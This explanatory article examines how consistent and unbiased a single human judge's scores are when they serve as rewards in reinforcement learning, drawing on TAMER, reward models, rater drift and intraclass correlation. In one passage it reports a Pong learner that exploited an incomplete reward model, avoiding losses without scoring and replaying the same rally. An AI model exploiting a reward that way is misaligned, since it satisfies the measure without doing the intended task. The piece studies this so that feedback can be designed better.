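# How consistently one human judge can score behaviour for reinforcement learning

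## How a person's score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. The uses listed in *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) include controlling plasma in nuclear fusion, steering stratospheric balloons and managing a power grid.

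In most reinforcement learning, a computer program calculates the reward. For some tasks nobody knows how to write that program, although almost anybody can tell whether the result is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In such cases a person can watch what the system does and score it, and the score is used as the reward.

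Suppose a robot arm has to learn to press a button. One person, the judge, watches short clips of the arm and scores each one from 0 (useless) to 10 (a clean press). The judge scores twenty clips in each of twenty sessions, and the arm keeps practising between sessions. In the first session it mostly waves about, by the tenth it often touches the button, and by the twentieth it usually presses it. The 400 scores are the only information the learner controlling the arm ever gets about what the arm should do.

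Real experiments come close to this. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people score a simulated arm from 0 to 10 on a button-pressing task, and about three hundred scores were enough to train it well. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) collected 400 judgments on a window-opening task in twenty batches of twenty, though from five volunteers rather than one.

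### States, actions and returns

The learner practises in episodes. Each starts with the arm in some initial position and lasts a set number of steps, 300 in Liu and colleagues' button experiment. At each step the learner receives a state *s*, which describes the situation, and picks an action *a*. In Meta-World, the collection of simulated arm tasks that includes the button, a state is a list of 39 numbers that give where the gripper is, how far open it is, where the objects are, the same facts one step earlier, and the location of the goal. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to set its fingers. The policy is the learner's current rule for choosing actions, usually written π(*a*|*s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

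After each action comes a reward *r*. The learner's objective is the discounted return, a sum of the rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the first step adds 10 to the return, and the same reward ten steps later adds about 3.5. Training changes the policy so that the average return rises.

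In *Meta-World* (2019), a program computes the reward for pressing a button in two parts. Up to 2 points depend on the gripper and its distance from the button. Once the gripper is close enough, up to 8 more depend on how far the button is pressed. McLean and colleagues explain that the designers wanted such rewards to be Markovian, meaning that they cannot depend on earlier states or hidden variables. In episodes with the same start, the same positions give the same reward throughout training.

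### Using the score as it stands

The simplest approach is to replace *r* with the judge's score and change nothing else. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes two early systems of this kind. Cobot, a software character in an online community, used its users' feedback as the reward in a standard algorithm. A learner in a virtual kitchen added the person's signal to a reward supplied by a program. More recently, according to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a system called GUIDE has done well on difficult visual tasks using a person's real-time scores as a dense reward, one that arrives almost continuously.

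Scoring every step by hand can take years. The designers of Meta-World's rewards aimed for tasks that a standard algorithm could learn in 20 million steps. A judge who scored one step every second would need more than 5,500 hours, or over two and a half years of forty-hour weeks. Christiano and colleagues call direct use of human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. GUIDE avoids this problem by fitting a second model to the person's scores, and that model continues scoring after the person stops.

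### TAMER: a model of the judge that the learner consults

Knox and Stone built such a model into the learner from the start. Their method is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The judge watches the learner act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. At every step the learner runs through the same loop:

1. It reads any feedback that the judge has given since the previous step.
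2. If there is some, it compares the feedback with what its model of the judge had predicted, and adjusts the model to shrink the error. If there is none, it leaves the model alone, because the judge may have looked away or stopped for the day.
3. It reads the new state and uses the model to predict, for every available action, how much approval the judge would give.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

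People react late, so a fast learner has already taken other steps by the time the judge presses a key. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over the last few steps, in proportion to the chance that the judge was reacting to each of them. In one test task, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Steps came about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a delay anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets a quarter, and the two before that get three-eighths each.

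A TAMER learner seeks the most approval now instead of maximising the discounted return. Knox, Stone and Breazeal equate this with a discount factor of 0 in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. They reason that the judge has already considered the consequences. For example, someone who sees the arm swing away from the button disapproves at once, without waiting for the episode to fail. The model therefore has to rank the actions available in each state as the judge would, but it need not reproduce the judge's exact numbers.

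In the original experiments, nine people trained Tetris players this way, and by the third game the learners were clearing about 66 lines per game. The best fully automatic methods learned more slowly but eventually did much better. They learned nothing in their first 500 games, but cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Later a single judge, Knox himself, used a +1 button and a −1 button to teach the wheeled robot Nexi five behaviours, with the same algorithm for all five. Teaching it to go up to an object took 27 minutes of active training. Some sessions failed, nearly always because of a mismatch between what Knox and the robot perceived. For example, the cameras might lose track of the object while Knox kept scoring as if they could still see it.

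### Reward models

TAMER learns while the judge watches, but a reward model lets most of the learning happen without the judge present. A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from past judgments to predict the reward for any state and action. The learner treats this prediction as an ordinary reward and maximises the discounted return.

The system of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. The policy acts and learns to earn more of the reward that a reward model predicts. The system cuts short clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person in pairs to compare. It also keeps refitting the reward model to all the judgments so far, which changes the rewards that the policy receives.

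Their judges gave comparisons, choosing the better of two clips of one or two seconds each. (They could also call a pair equal, or decline to compare it.) To fit a reward model to such choices, one adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, calls the totals R(A) and R(B), and sets

P(judge prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess. Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match the judge's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random.

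A reward model can also be trained on absolute scores. Liu and colleagues convert the scores into comparisons and train the model to predict a higher total reward for the clip with the higher score. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, take one clip from each grade, rank the clips by predicted return, and penalise the squared gap between rank and grade. They tried this with eight people, fitting a separate reward model to 100 of each person's ratings. On a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, the resulting policies did only slightly worse than those trained on computer-generated ratings.

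A small number of judgments can steer a large amount of training because the reward model can predict a reward for every step of practice, including the great majority that nobody watches. Each judgment takes a person several seconds, while a prediction takes almost no time. If the robot arm practises for 3,000 episodes of 300 steps, as in the standard button run of Liu and colleagues, 400 scores yield 900,000 rewards, or 2,250 for each score. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a reward model cuts the human effort by roughly three orders of magnitude.

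Using a reward model does not always reduce the amount of human feedback needed. In Cao and colleagues' window-opening experiment, a standard reward-model method performed poorly with 400 human comparisons. Their own method learned faster, but it started from a rough hand-written reward, so the comparisons only had to correct that reward.

The judge also can't do all the scoring at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues tested this with simulated judges who answered questions only at the beginning. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the real goal. In the video game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over. The judge therefore has to keep scoring as the learner improves, which is why the robot arm needs sessions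 spread over its training rather than one long sitting.

### Nine hundred comparisons and a backflip

The best-known example of one judge being enough comes from the same paper. Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, a task for which no reward function existed. Training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the policy meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

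Nine hundred answers in an hour is one every four seconds, which is consistent with the average of three to five seconds per answer for contractors in the paper's other experiments. The judge saw 1,800 clips of one or two seconds each, at most an hour of footage, or about 1 per cent of what the robot did. OpenAI reports that its staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked, but the result was "a lot less elegant".

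The case is weaker evidence about single judges in general than its fame suggests. The paper credits the feedback for its new behaviours to "the authors", while the announcement refers to "a human evaluator". One person therefore probably gave all 900 answers, but the paper does not say so. Whoever gave them knew how the algorithm worked, the goal was easy to recognise, and the work took less than an hour. The judge also never had to remember a standard, because both clips were on the screen together. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons for a related reason, having found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks.

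### The same event and the same number

The judge of the robot arm has none of these advantages. The judge gives absolute scores over many sessions, and the arm behaves quite differently in the last session than in the first. Yet the methods above mostly treat a score as a measurement of a fixed quantity in the judge's head. For their main proofs, Kharyal and colleagues explicitly assume that the person has an unknown but deterministic reward function and scores every clip by it without noise.

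Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a true reward function might not exist when judgments rest on subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. Knox and Stone suspected that a judge's feedback is "a moving target" because people probably expect more as the learner improves, but they had not tested this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and treats the claim that human feedback is not an ordinary reward as the central theoretical insight of this line of work.

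For the robot arm, 400 scores make 79,800 possible pairs of clips under the method of Liu and colleagues, and 95 per cent of those pairs combine clips from different sessions. Suppose the judge gives a clumsy touch a 6 in session 2 and then, after becoming stricter, gives a better one a 5 in session 18. The reward model then learns that the clumsy touch was better. A coded reward cannot cause this error, because it always returns the same number for the same event. A person may score the same clip differently in two sessions, and the effect on training depends on how far apart the scores are and how much of that difference the learner can tolerate.

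## What it means for a judge to be consistent and unbiased

A judge can give the same clip two different scores because they have become stricter, have started to bunch scores in the middle of the scale, or were distracted by a ringing phone. Each cause affects training differently, so it helps to give each its own term in an equation.

Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, has a very simple equation to start from. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give it as X = T + E: an observed score equals a true score plus an error. A later approach, generalizability theory, replaces the single error with several, one for each source of variation. For one judge who scores over many sessions, a useful split is

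score(i, t) = severity(t) + scale use(t) × quality(i) + stable pattern(i) + occasion noise(i, t)

where i is an item, such as one clip of the robot arm, and t is a session.

Quality is how good the clip really is, on the same 0 to 10 scale as the scores. For now, we assume that it depends only on how far the arm presses the button. It stays the same each time the judge sees the clip.

Severity is the amount the judge adds to every score in a session. It is negative in a strict session, so a severity of −1 lowers every clip's score by one point.

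Scale use determines how far apart the scores of good and bad clips are. If two clips differ by four points in quality, their scores differ by four points at a scale use of 1 and by two at 0.5. Because scale use multiplies quality, lowering it alone would pull scores towards 0, so a judge who crowds scores towards the middle changes severity too. With a severity of 2.5 and a scale use of 0.5, a useless clip gets 2.5 and a perfect one gets 7.5.

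The stable pattern is whatever the judge regularly adds or subtracts for other features of the clip. For example, one judge might always add half a point when the arm moves smoothly. Occasion noise is the remainder, which differs each time the judge sees the clip and averages zero over many viewings.

Take a smooth clip of quality 6 that the judge scores in session 4 and again in session 15:

- Session 4: −1 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.0
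- Session 15: 1 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 7.0

Severity accounts for 2 points of the 3-point gap, scale use for 0.6 and occasion noise for 0.4. The liking for smooth movement did not contribute to the gap because it raised both scores equally.

Drift is a change in the systematic terms. A judge can drift by growing stricter, spreading scores more widely, or changing criteria. For instance, a judge who starts to care about smoothness in session 12 has replaced one stable pattern with another. Occasion noise is not drift, however large it is, because it has no direction.

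### Can anyone see the terms separately?

With enough data, a statistical model can detect changes in a rater's severity and habits in how they use the grades. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, fitted such a model to essay marks. It has a separate severity for each rater on each day, and separate thresholds for how each rater uses the five grades. Ten people marked 134 essays normally over four days, and five more were told to mark them in unusual ways. One of the five had to be harsher on days 2 and 4 than on days 1 and 3. On a scale where higher numbers mean harsher marking and the writers' ability has a standard deviation of 1, the model estimated this person's severity at −0.35, 0.16, −0.68 and 0.17 on the four days. Another had to use mainly grades 1, 3 and 5, and the model detected that too.

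Uto could do this because many people had marked the same essays. The robot's judge works alone and normally scores each clip once. If the average score rises from 4 in session 8 to 5 in session 9, the arm may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, faced a version of this limit even with overlapping reviewers. They analysed 2,611 recordings of an AI agent interviewing job applicants. Because two reviewers shared most of the later batches, they could separate one reviewer's severity from the other's. But if both reviewers had changed their standards together, the change would have been "indistinguishable from movement in the agent", so Zhang and Esposito had to assume that this did not happen.

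The same data show why the equation needs another term besides severity. One reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations below the other on latency, the length of the agent's pauses, but the two agreed on whether the video froze. They differed most on questions of degree and least on questions about whether something had happened. If a reviewer is harsher only on clips with long pauses, the pattern is stable, but applying the same correction to all of that reviewer's scores would not remove it.

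### Four properties and four judges

People may call a judge consistent or fair and mean any of four things:

- The judge repeats their own scores when the same clip comes round again.
- The judge is right on average, so that errors upwards and downwards balance.
- The judge ranks clips correctly, giving the better clip the higher score.
- The judge agrees with other judges.

Four invented judges of the robot arm show how easily these come apart.

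The strict judge always scores two points low and is otherwise perfect. Their average scores are too low, but they rank the clips correctly except at the bottom of the scale. Scores cannot go below 0, so clips of quality 0, 1 and 2 all get 0. In the first session, when the arm mostly waves about, many clips may fall in that range, and the learner then gets the same score for a hopeless attempt as for a slightly promising one.

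The alternating judge scores every clip one point too high in odd sessions and one point too low in even ones. Over twenty sessions of equal size, the errors cancel exactly. The judge ranks clips perfectly within a session, but can score a clip from an odd session above a better one from an even session. A consistency check that repeated clips from session 1 in session 3 would miss this, because the judge would give them identical scores both times.

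The speed judge always adds four points when the arm moves fast and subtracts four when it moves slowly. A slow, nearly complete press of quality 8 gets 4, and a fast miss of quality 2 gets 6. If half the clips are fast, this judge is also right on average.

The noisy judge has no systematic faults but makes random errors with a standard deviation of two points. When two clips differ in quality by one point, this judge's scores rank them correctly only about 64 per cent of the time. If the judge scores each clip sixteen times, the averages rank them correctly about 92 per cent of the time.

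| Judge | Repeats own scores | Right on average | Ranks clips correctly | Agrees with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Exactly | No, two points low | Yes, except near 0 | On order, not on numbers |
| Alternating | Only if both sessions are odd or both even | Yes | Within a session | Better over many sessions than in one |
| Speed | Exactly | Yes, if half the clips are fast | No | Only with others who like speed |
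| Noisy | Roughly | Yes | After many scores | Loosely |

Mean squared error, a common summary of error, ranks these judges in a misleading order. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat judgment as measurement with the mind as the instrument. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies their ideas to cancer treatment, gives their equation as mean squared error = bias² + noise². The result is 4 for the strict judge (ignoring the bottom of the scale), 4 for the noisy judge, 16 for the speed judge and only 1 for the alternating judge. But the strict judge would be a better choice than the alternating judge for teaching a learner which of two clips is better, because the strict judge's errors, though twice as large, are always the same.

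### Repeatable and wrong

Psychometrics distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability concerns how much of a score is error that would come out differently next time. Peh and colleagues stress that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. For example, the same scores from the speed judge are quite good for teaching the arm to move fast but useless for teaching it to press the button.

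*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a merely reliable judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. Similarly, a person who gives every clip a 5 repeats their scores perfectly, and is right on average if the clips deserve a 5 on average.

Chen and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, so a good judge should keep the same verdict. Others changed the correct verdict, for example by deleting a hedge, and human annotators confirmed which edits did so. At comparable settings, the models kept their verdict after 94.5 per cent of the wording-only edits, but changed it after only 31.9 per cent of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

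Chen and colleagues also prove that neither percentage limits the other. The second percentage counts any change of verdict, so a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would score 100% on it. This is why they insist on reporting the two together.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) directly compares repeatability with correctness, using "reliability" in its everyday sense of trustworthiness. A small language model answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people and two automatic judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100. The automatic judges scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

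| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of error, in points | 27.71 | 18.64 |
| Average error, in points | +23.04 | +9.54 |

LLaMA gave the same score again more often, but its scores matched the people's less well. Disagreement among the people does not easily explain the weaker match, since the average correlation between any two people's scores was 0.967. The two automatic judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531, higher than either judge's correlation with the people, so agreement between the two judges would also have been a poor guide to how well they matched people.

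The evidence is stronger for the size of the errors than for the ranking. The 95 per cent intervals for the two average error sizes don't overlap (25.67 to 29.89 and 16.96 to 20.45), while those for the two correlations overlap heavily. With only two automatic judges, the study can't show that more repeatable judges tend to be worse, and there is no reason to think that they do. It does give a clear counterexample to the idea that a judge who always gives the same score must be right.

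Automatic judges don't always repeat their own scores either. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well they agreed with their own earlier runs using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On a set of chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 reached 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.507, both below the usual threshold of 0.8. These figures don't carry over to a human judge, because people have their own reasons for inconsistency, but the distinction between repeating a score and getting it right still applies.

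### Unbiased compared with what?

Calling a judge unbiased means little without naming the standard. JCGM's *measurement trueness*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines trueness as how closely the average of endlessly repeated measurements agrees with a reference value. JCGM is the joint committee that maintains the vocabulary. Random error does not affect trueness, but trueness is undefined without a reference value.

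For the robot's judge, there are at least four candidates. Suppose the arm presses the button all the way but moves jerkily, and the judge gives the clip an 8.

If the standard is an objective outcome, such as how far the button moved, the clip deserves a 10 and the judge's 8 is two points too low. If the standard is a written rubric that takes off two points for jerky movement, the 8 is correct. If it is the average opinion of a population, and that average is 9, the judge is one point too low. If it is the judge's own considered view, there is no error as long as the judge would still give an 8 after watching the clip calmly and thinking it over.

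Which of these standards to choose depends on what the learner is for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction for people who label text. Under a prescriptive approach, labellers apply one belief set out in the guidelines, while under a descriptive approach they report their own beliefs, which makes the data a survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should openly choose one approach or the other.

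When the judge's own considered view is the standard, the stable pattern is not an error. A person who wants a robot that moves smoothly in their kitchen is right to give extra points for smooth movement, and a correction that removed those points would remove part of what the learner has to learn. The judge's usual severity is also harmless, because it is just where this person's scale begins. The only remaining errors are departures from the person's own standard, through occasion noise or drift.

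The same quirk can therefore be called either bias or noise. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calls everything that stays with a judge bias. Kahneman and his co-authors count lasting differences between judges as noise. They usually write about organisations in which any of several people might handle a case, so the decision depends partly on who happens to handle it. When a robot has a single judge, this element of chance is absent, and the same bias enters every decision, as Arbuzov says of an interviewer who sees all of an employer's applicants.

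The judge's own view can serve as a standard only if the judge has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that people who rate language model outputs always do. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Such people seem to have had no opinion to report. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and may form a different one next time.

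Repeat scores can reveal missing or improvised opinions, but not a misunderstanding of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". The rater gives stable, sincere answers to a question the researchers didn't mean to ask. A judge who is told to reward "good control" of the arm, and takes that to mean speed, would look just as dependable.

### From an unbiased judge to correct rewards

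Suppose everyone agrees on the standard and the judge is unbiased by it. It's then tempting to conclude that the learner will receive good rewards, even if single scores wander:

1. The judge's average error is zero.
2. Errors average out over many scores.
3. Therefore the rewards rank behaviour correctly.

Both premises can be true in some sense while the conclusion is false. The first premise is exactly true of the alternating judge. The second is true of independent occasion noise, which is why sixteen scores for each clip made the noisy judge usable. But a correct ranking requires the average error to be the same for each kind of behaviour. The average error over all 400 scores can be zero even if one kind of behaviour is scored a point too high and another a point too low.

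Suppose the arm mostly hovers near the button in session 5, which is worth 3, and by session 6 mostly touches it, which is worth 4. The alternating judge is generous in session 5 and gives the hovering clips 4, then is harsh in session 6 and gives the touching clips 3. The average error over the forty clips is zero, but the scores rank hovering above touching.

More scores from the same two sessions would not help, because all the scores in a session share its severity. Arbuzov gives the general formula for averaging k errors that each have variance σ² and correlate with one another at ρ:

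variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As k grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and ρ remains. Suppose that severity varies between sessions with a standard deviation of one point, and that occasion noise has the same standard deviation. Then σ² is 2, and ρ is 0.5 for scores within one session. A single score has a typical error of about 1.4 points. Averaging twenty scores from one session reduces this only to about 1.0, while averaging twenty scores from twenty sessions with unrelated severities would reduce it to about 0.3.

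Even then, a judge's severities in different sessions may be related. Uto models each day's severity as the previous day's plus a random step, because a rater's severity tends to be similar on neighbouring days. This assumption improved the fit to the essay marks. If a judge's severity changes in the same way, a kind of clumsy touch that appears only in sessions 8 to 11 will be scored with four similar severities, and their effects will cancel out very little.

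Gradual drift causes a further problem because the arm improves during training. A judge who grows stricter over the same period is most generous to the worst behaviour and harshest on the best. If the judge's error falls steadily from +2 in the first session to −2 in the last, the average error is again zero, but four points of improvement don't appear in the scores.

Something like this happened to the interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied. Between 9 May and 10 August 2026, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations once they allowed for who did the scoring, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. A stricter reviewer had joined in May, and the lower scores cancelled most of the improvement. The cause was a change in the mix of reviewers rather than in one person's standards, but a single judge who became stricter by the same amount would have lowered the average in the same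 way.

An inconsistent rater's errors may also lean in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their analysis of existing ratings, the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If those raters had only been adding random noise, the averages should have stayed roughly the same. The remaining raters may also have held different views, so inconsistency may not explain the whole shift. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that errors in unstable scores will cancel out.

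The argument can be repaired with the stronger premise that the judge scores every kind of behaviour in the same mix of sessions. Changes in severity then affect every kind equally, and with enough sessions the averages come out in the right order. A stable pattern in the judge's scoring would remain, and whether that is welcome depends on the standard. Ordinary training does not produce such a mix, because the judge has no clean press to score in session 1 and the arm has stopped waving about by session 20.

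## Measuring a judge against their own earlier scores

When the arm's average score rises, either the arm or the judge may have changed. A recorded clip stays the same, so if the judge gives it a 6 in session 4 and a 4 in session 15, the difference comes from the judge. Researchers call this repeated scoring a test–retest design. It measures intra-rater reliability, which is how well a judge's scores reproduce the judge's earlier scores for the same items.

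Few people who collect human judgments for machine learning measure judges against their own earlier scores. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing for *Consistency is Key* (2025) and found only 56 that reported doing so. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) interviewed people who manage labelling projects, and one of them, when asked about checking one's own work, said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

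### Choosing and hiding the repeats

Suppose the robot's judge rescores three old clips in every session from session 3 onwards. This adds 54 scores to the original 400.

The repeated clips should resemble the ones the judge normally scores. Abercrombie and colleagues repeated only items on which earlier labellers had disagreed, so their results describe hard cases. Repeats can also be unusually easy, as in Pizzorno's *Correction as Annotation* (2026). Pizzorno worked alone on the grammar of 1,804 medieval Latin sentences and, by chance, analysed 64 word sequences again weeks or months later. The two analyses agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but Pizzorno calls this an upper bound because exact repeats are the easiest to analyse consistently.

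Clips for rescoring should be chosen at random from each earlier session, rather than because their first scores look odd. A surprisingly high score probably contains an upward error, so the next score will tend to be lower even if the judge's standard hasn't changed.

The judge should not know which clips are repeats. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to score seven research ideas in each of two rounds. The researchers did not know that one idea appeared in both rounds. That idea came from a published paper and the others came from an AI system, so Zhang and colleagues formatted all the ideas the same way and shuffled their order. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of texts and saw some pairs again much later, with the two texts in reverse order.

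Repeated clips are harder to hide from the judge when the learner is improving. By session 18 the arm usually presses the button, so a clip in which it waves about is obviously old. Mixing in a few old clips that the judge has never scored would help, because then an old-looking clip might not be a repeat.

Zhang and colleagues had each researcher score one idea again. This shows how consistent the researchers were as a group, but not how consistent any one of them was. To test a single judge, that judge must score many clips more than once.

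### Memory, learning and the gap between scores

A judge who remembers giving a clip a 6 can give it another 6 without judging it again. This makes the judge look more consistent than they are, so the usual remedy is to wait before having them rescore the clip.

Nobody has settled how long a judge should wait before scoring the same items again. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, 15 didn't give enough information to work out the gap. In most of the others, people saw the repeats in the same session. The longer gaps ranged from a few minutes to a year. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks when they ran their own test. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert relabelled the same Sumerian myths after gaps of five weeks to ten months.

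Two of the 56 papers compared different gaps between scorings, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew. Either fading memory or a real change in people's standards would produce this result. No single gap can separate the two, because a short gap leaves the memory intact and a long one gives the judge's standards time to change.

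The gap also determines which errors the test can detect. Two scores from the same session differ only because of occasion noise, while scores from different sessions also differ because the judge's severity and use of the scale change. The robot's judge should see repeats after gaps of different lengths, because a fixed gap of two sessions would miss the alternating judge's errors.

Memory raises a judge's agreement with their earlier scores, but learning can lower it. If a judge understands the task better in session 15 than in session 4, the new score should sometimes differ from the old one. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for manipulation techniques in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, and then in the original 30 again. They became faster and more confident, but often changed their labels. Markiewicz and colleagues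 point out that perfect self-agreement would have ruled out any improvement.

To test whether the changes were improvements, the researchers gave a language model 30 examples with either the early or the late labels and had it predict the labels on the other dialogues. The late labels led to slightly better predictions (0.536 against 0.521 on a measure of overlap). This is weak evidence that the late labels were more correct. The same people had made the early labels before a session that answered their questions about the task, and had made both the late labels and the labels on the other dialogues after it. The late labels may have led to better predictions only because they followed the same conventions as the labels being predicted.

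In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts, and their new scores agreed with each other more than either person's new scores agreed with their own old ones. Random noise alone would not produce this pattern, so the two had probably moved towards a shared understanding. But a low retest result is not enough to show that a judge has learned. In the study by Markiewicz and colleagues, the experts were more consistent than the non-experts and also showed more signs of improvement.

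Repeats also add to the judge's work. For the robot's judge, 54 extra clips add about 14 per cent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that carelessness, distraction and relaxed standards when tired can distort a retest. Longer work makes all three worse.

### Exact agreement, near agreement and correlation

Suppose the judge gives ten clips the scores 1 through 10. The judge then becomes stricter and, when scoring the same clips again, gives each one exactly one point less.

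Exact agreement is the share of clips that get the same score twice. Here it is 0.

Agreement within a tolerance is the share of repeat scores that fall within a set distance of the originals. With a tolerance of one point, it is 100 per cent here. This number depends heavily on the scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeat was within one point of the original rating, but on its five-point scale, ratings picked at random would be that close 52 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent on a scale from 0 to 10.

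The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line. Here they follow one perfectly, so the correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if the judge had halved every score, because correlation doesn't measure severity or scale use.

The same ten clips therefore give 0, 100 per cent or a perfect 1, depending on the measure. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* distinguishes reliability, the ability to tell items apart, from agreement, the degree to which scores are identical. The results differ because the stricter judge can still tell the clips apart but no longer gives them the same scores as before.

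### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, compares the differences between clips with the judge's inconsistency. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, start from a table with one row for each item and one column for each round of measurement. For a judge who scores every clip in each round, their model is

score = overall average + clip + round + noise

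The clip term is how far above or below average this judge consistently rates a clip. It includes the judge's stable pattern as well as the clip's quality, because both recur in every round. The speed judge, who rewards fast movement, would therefore get a perfect coefficient. The round term is a shift that affects every clip in a round equally, as severity does. Noise is everything else, including the uneven effects of a change in how the judge uses the scale.

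Writing σ² for the variance of each term gives two versions of the coefficient:

consistency ICC = σ²(clip) / [σ²(clip) + σ²(noise)]

absolute-agreement ICC = σ²(clip) / [σ²(clip) + σ²(round) + σ²(noise)]

Only the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) counts a shift in scores between rounds as an error. Statistical software often labels the consistency version ICC(C,1) and the absolute-agreement version ICC(A,1), following *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996). The 1 means the coefficient describes single scores rather than averages.

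Liljequist and colleagues estimate the three variances from the table itself. With two rounds, the calculation for the ten clips is short:

1. The noise variance is half the variance of the differences between each clip's two scores. All ten differences are −1, so it is 0.
2. The clip variance is the variance of the clips' average scores, minus half the noise variance. The averages run from 0.5 to 9.5, so it is 9.17.
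3. The round variance is the variance of the two rounds' averages, minus a tenth of the noise variance (because there are ten clips). The averages are 5.5 and 4.5, so it is 0.5.

The consistency ICC is 9.17 / 9.17 = 1. The absolute-agreement ICC, which penalises shifts, is 9.17 / 9.67, or about 0.95, even though the judge did not repeat a single score. A two-point shift would still give 0.82 if the scale had enough room at the bottom.

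Liljequist and colleagues suggest comparing the consistency ICC with the absolute-agreement ICC, since a much higher consistency ICC points to a systematic shift. They also give a formal test that compares the shift with the noise, and it would easily detect the one-point shift here. The coefficients alone, 1 and 0.95, might not raise suspicion. They are close because the clips differ so much from one another that one point barely affects the ratio.

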